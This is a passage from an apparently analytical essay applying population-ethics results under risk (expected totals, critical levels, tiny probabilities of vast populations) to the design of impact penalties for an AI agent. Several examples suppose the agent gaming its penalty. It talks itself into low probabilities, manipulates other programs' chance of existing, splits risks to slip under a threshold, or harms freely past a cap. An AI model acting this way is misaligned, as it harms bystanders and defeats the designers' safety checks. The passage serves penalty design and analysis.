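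A rule that ranks options only by their lowest possible total wellbeing can also work against the people it is supposed to protect. Gustafsson and colleagues show that a planner using this rule again chooses the option that is worse for Bob. That option's possible totals are 2 and 7, and the other's are 10 and 1, so the planner prefers a minimum of 2 to a minimum of 1.

The 10 per cent threshold does reward the precaution, but it ignores possible agents that fall just below it, however many there are. A thousand possible agents with a 9 per cent chance each are not counted, although their expected total loss would be 360.

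Using the highest plausible probabilities gives a pessimistic expected total with no such edge, so every reduction in those probabilities lowers the penalty. But it blocks some useful work. If the task reward were 15, an agent would act if the penalty were the expected total of 12, but not if it were the cautious figure of 20. The agent would also gain by persuading itself that high probabilities are implausible, so someone else should set the range of plausible probabilities.

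### When existence itself is a gamble

An action can change the chance that someone exists as well as how well off they are. Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, ask how to compare options when both existence and well-being are uncertain. Under their main axiom, if two possible people's chances of existing have a fixed sum, it is better, all else equal, for more of that chance to go to the person who would be better off.

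Suppose an agent can give one of two programs a 70 per cent chance of running and the other a 30 per cent chance. The programs would have values of 10 and 4 if they ran. Giving the larger chance to the better-off program yields an expected total of 8.2, and giving it to the other yields 5.8.

Spears and Zuber show that some rules designed to reduce inequality violate this axiom, even though it sounds obvious. In their example, a third possible person with low wellbeing would sometimes exist alongside the better-off person. Under such a rule, it may then be better to give more of the chance to the worse-off person, because this avoids an unequal outcome.

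They prove that the axiom, together with five standard conditions, leaves only one family of rules. Options must be ranked by the expected value of

$$\sum_i \big(g(u_i)-g(c)\big)$$

where the sum covers whoever exists, $u_i$ is person $i$'s lifetime wellbeing, $c$ is a critical level, and $g$ is a function that rises with wellbeing. If $g$ rises more slowly at higher levels, the rule gives priority to the worse off. The five conditions are that gains without losses are improvements, that people's identities don't matter, that the ranking has no sudden jumps for a fixed population, that society maximises an expected value, and that adding someone is neutral in at least one case.

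Gustafsson and colleagues reach rules of the same kind without assuming that society maximises an expected value. One of their main principles is that an option is better if it is better for someone who is sure to exist and worse for nobody. This principle supports Bob's side in the earlier case.

A penalty that used such a rule would also reward the AI agent for raising or lowering the chance that another agent exists. With $g(u)=u$ and a critical level of zero, an 80 per cent chance of a newcomer with value 10 offsets an injury of 8. With a critical level of 5, the AI agent gains 1 unit by cutting an idle program's chance of existing by 20 percentage points. The theorem doesn't determine the critical level. It also doesn't support the person-affecting penalty, which violates the condition about identities by counting people differently depending on whether they exist in the baseline.

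### Tiny chances of vast populations

The main objection to expected totals is that a very unlikely outcome can dominate them if it involves enough agents. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023), in *Population ethics under risk*, prove a general version. Let $V$ be any measure of a population's value that has no upper limit. Take any populations $x$ and $y$, and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. There is then some population $z$ for which

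$$p\,V(y)+(1-p)\,V(z) > V(x)$$

Suppose everyone in $x$ has an excellent life and everyone in $y$ has a terrible one. Even if a gamble between $y$ and $z$ is 99.9999 per cent likely to lead to $y$, an expected-value rule ranks it above the certainty of $x$ when $z$ is good enough. Under total utilitarianism, $z$ can be good enough if it contains enough people, even if their lives are barely worth living.

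The same algebra applies to losses with no upper limit. A one-in-a-billion chance that a trillion programs each lose 1 unit adds 1,000 to the expected total loss. An agent would rather injure 100 bystanders at a loss of 8 each, for a total of 800, than take that risk. If every action carries some such risk, and inaction counts as harmless under the do-nothing baseline, the agent may never act.

Shiller finds that consumer products such as virtual friends are likely to make up most digital minds in the median case. But the expected number of digital minds depends mostly on unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of other kinds, mainly participants in simulations and replacements for white-collar workers. A penalty based on the expected number would therefore depend heavily on the scenarios for which we have the least evidence.

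Switching to an average replaces this problem with the opposite one, in which an unlikely but very small population can dominate the choice. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* describes Ava, an average utilitarian who is almost sure that $10^{18}$ beings with welfare exist. She gives a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the view that she is the only such being. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand others a thousand units each. Taking the unit herself raises expected average welfare about a thousand times as much, because in the unlikely case that she is alone, it raises the average by a whole unit.

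The same paper also points out that expected averages give little weight to hypotheses on which insects or simple AI systems are sentient, since these imply larger populations. A designer unsure whether programs count would face this problem. Suppose there is an even chance that 1,000 programs count alongside the four bystanders. The expected average loss is about 0.5 if every program loses 1 unit, and about 1 if one bystander is injured and loses 8 units. The expected total losses are 500 and 8. The two methods would differ less if there were also a large background population that certainly counted.

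One reply is to ignore very small probabilities. According to *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, philosophers generally consider this unsatisfactory. It would also add another threshold to the penalty, which the agent could stay under by splitting a large risk into many small ones. If the penalty excludes chances below one in a million, a thousand separate actions that each have a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster add nothing to it, even though the chance that at least one of them does is about one in 2,000.

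Another reply is to put an upper limit on value. Arrhenius and Stefánsson are sceptical of such theories, though they accept that their results may be a reason to reconsider. Limiting population size alone would not be enough, because each person's wellbeing could still be unlimited. If a penalty capped the counted loss at 1,000, the one-in-a-billion risk would add only a millionth of a unit to it. But once an agent had caused a loss of 1,000, it could harm anyone else without further penalty.

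A designer can avoid that cap by limiting what the agent can affect. Suppose the office assistant can access only one server, which holds at most 5,000 programs, and no program can lose more than 10. The total loss then can't exceed 50,000, so a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst outcome adds only 0.00005 to the expected loss, and the penalty still counts every victim in full. This calculation holds only if the limit on access does, so the designer would still need to estimate the chance that the assistant could reach other machines and how many programs it might find there.
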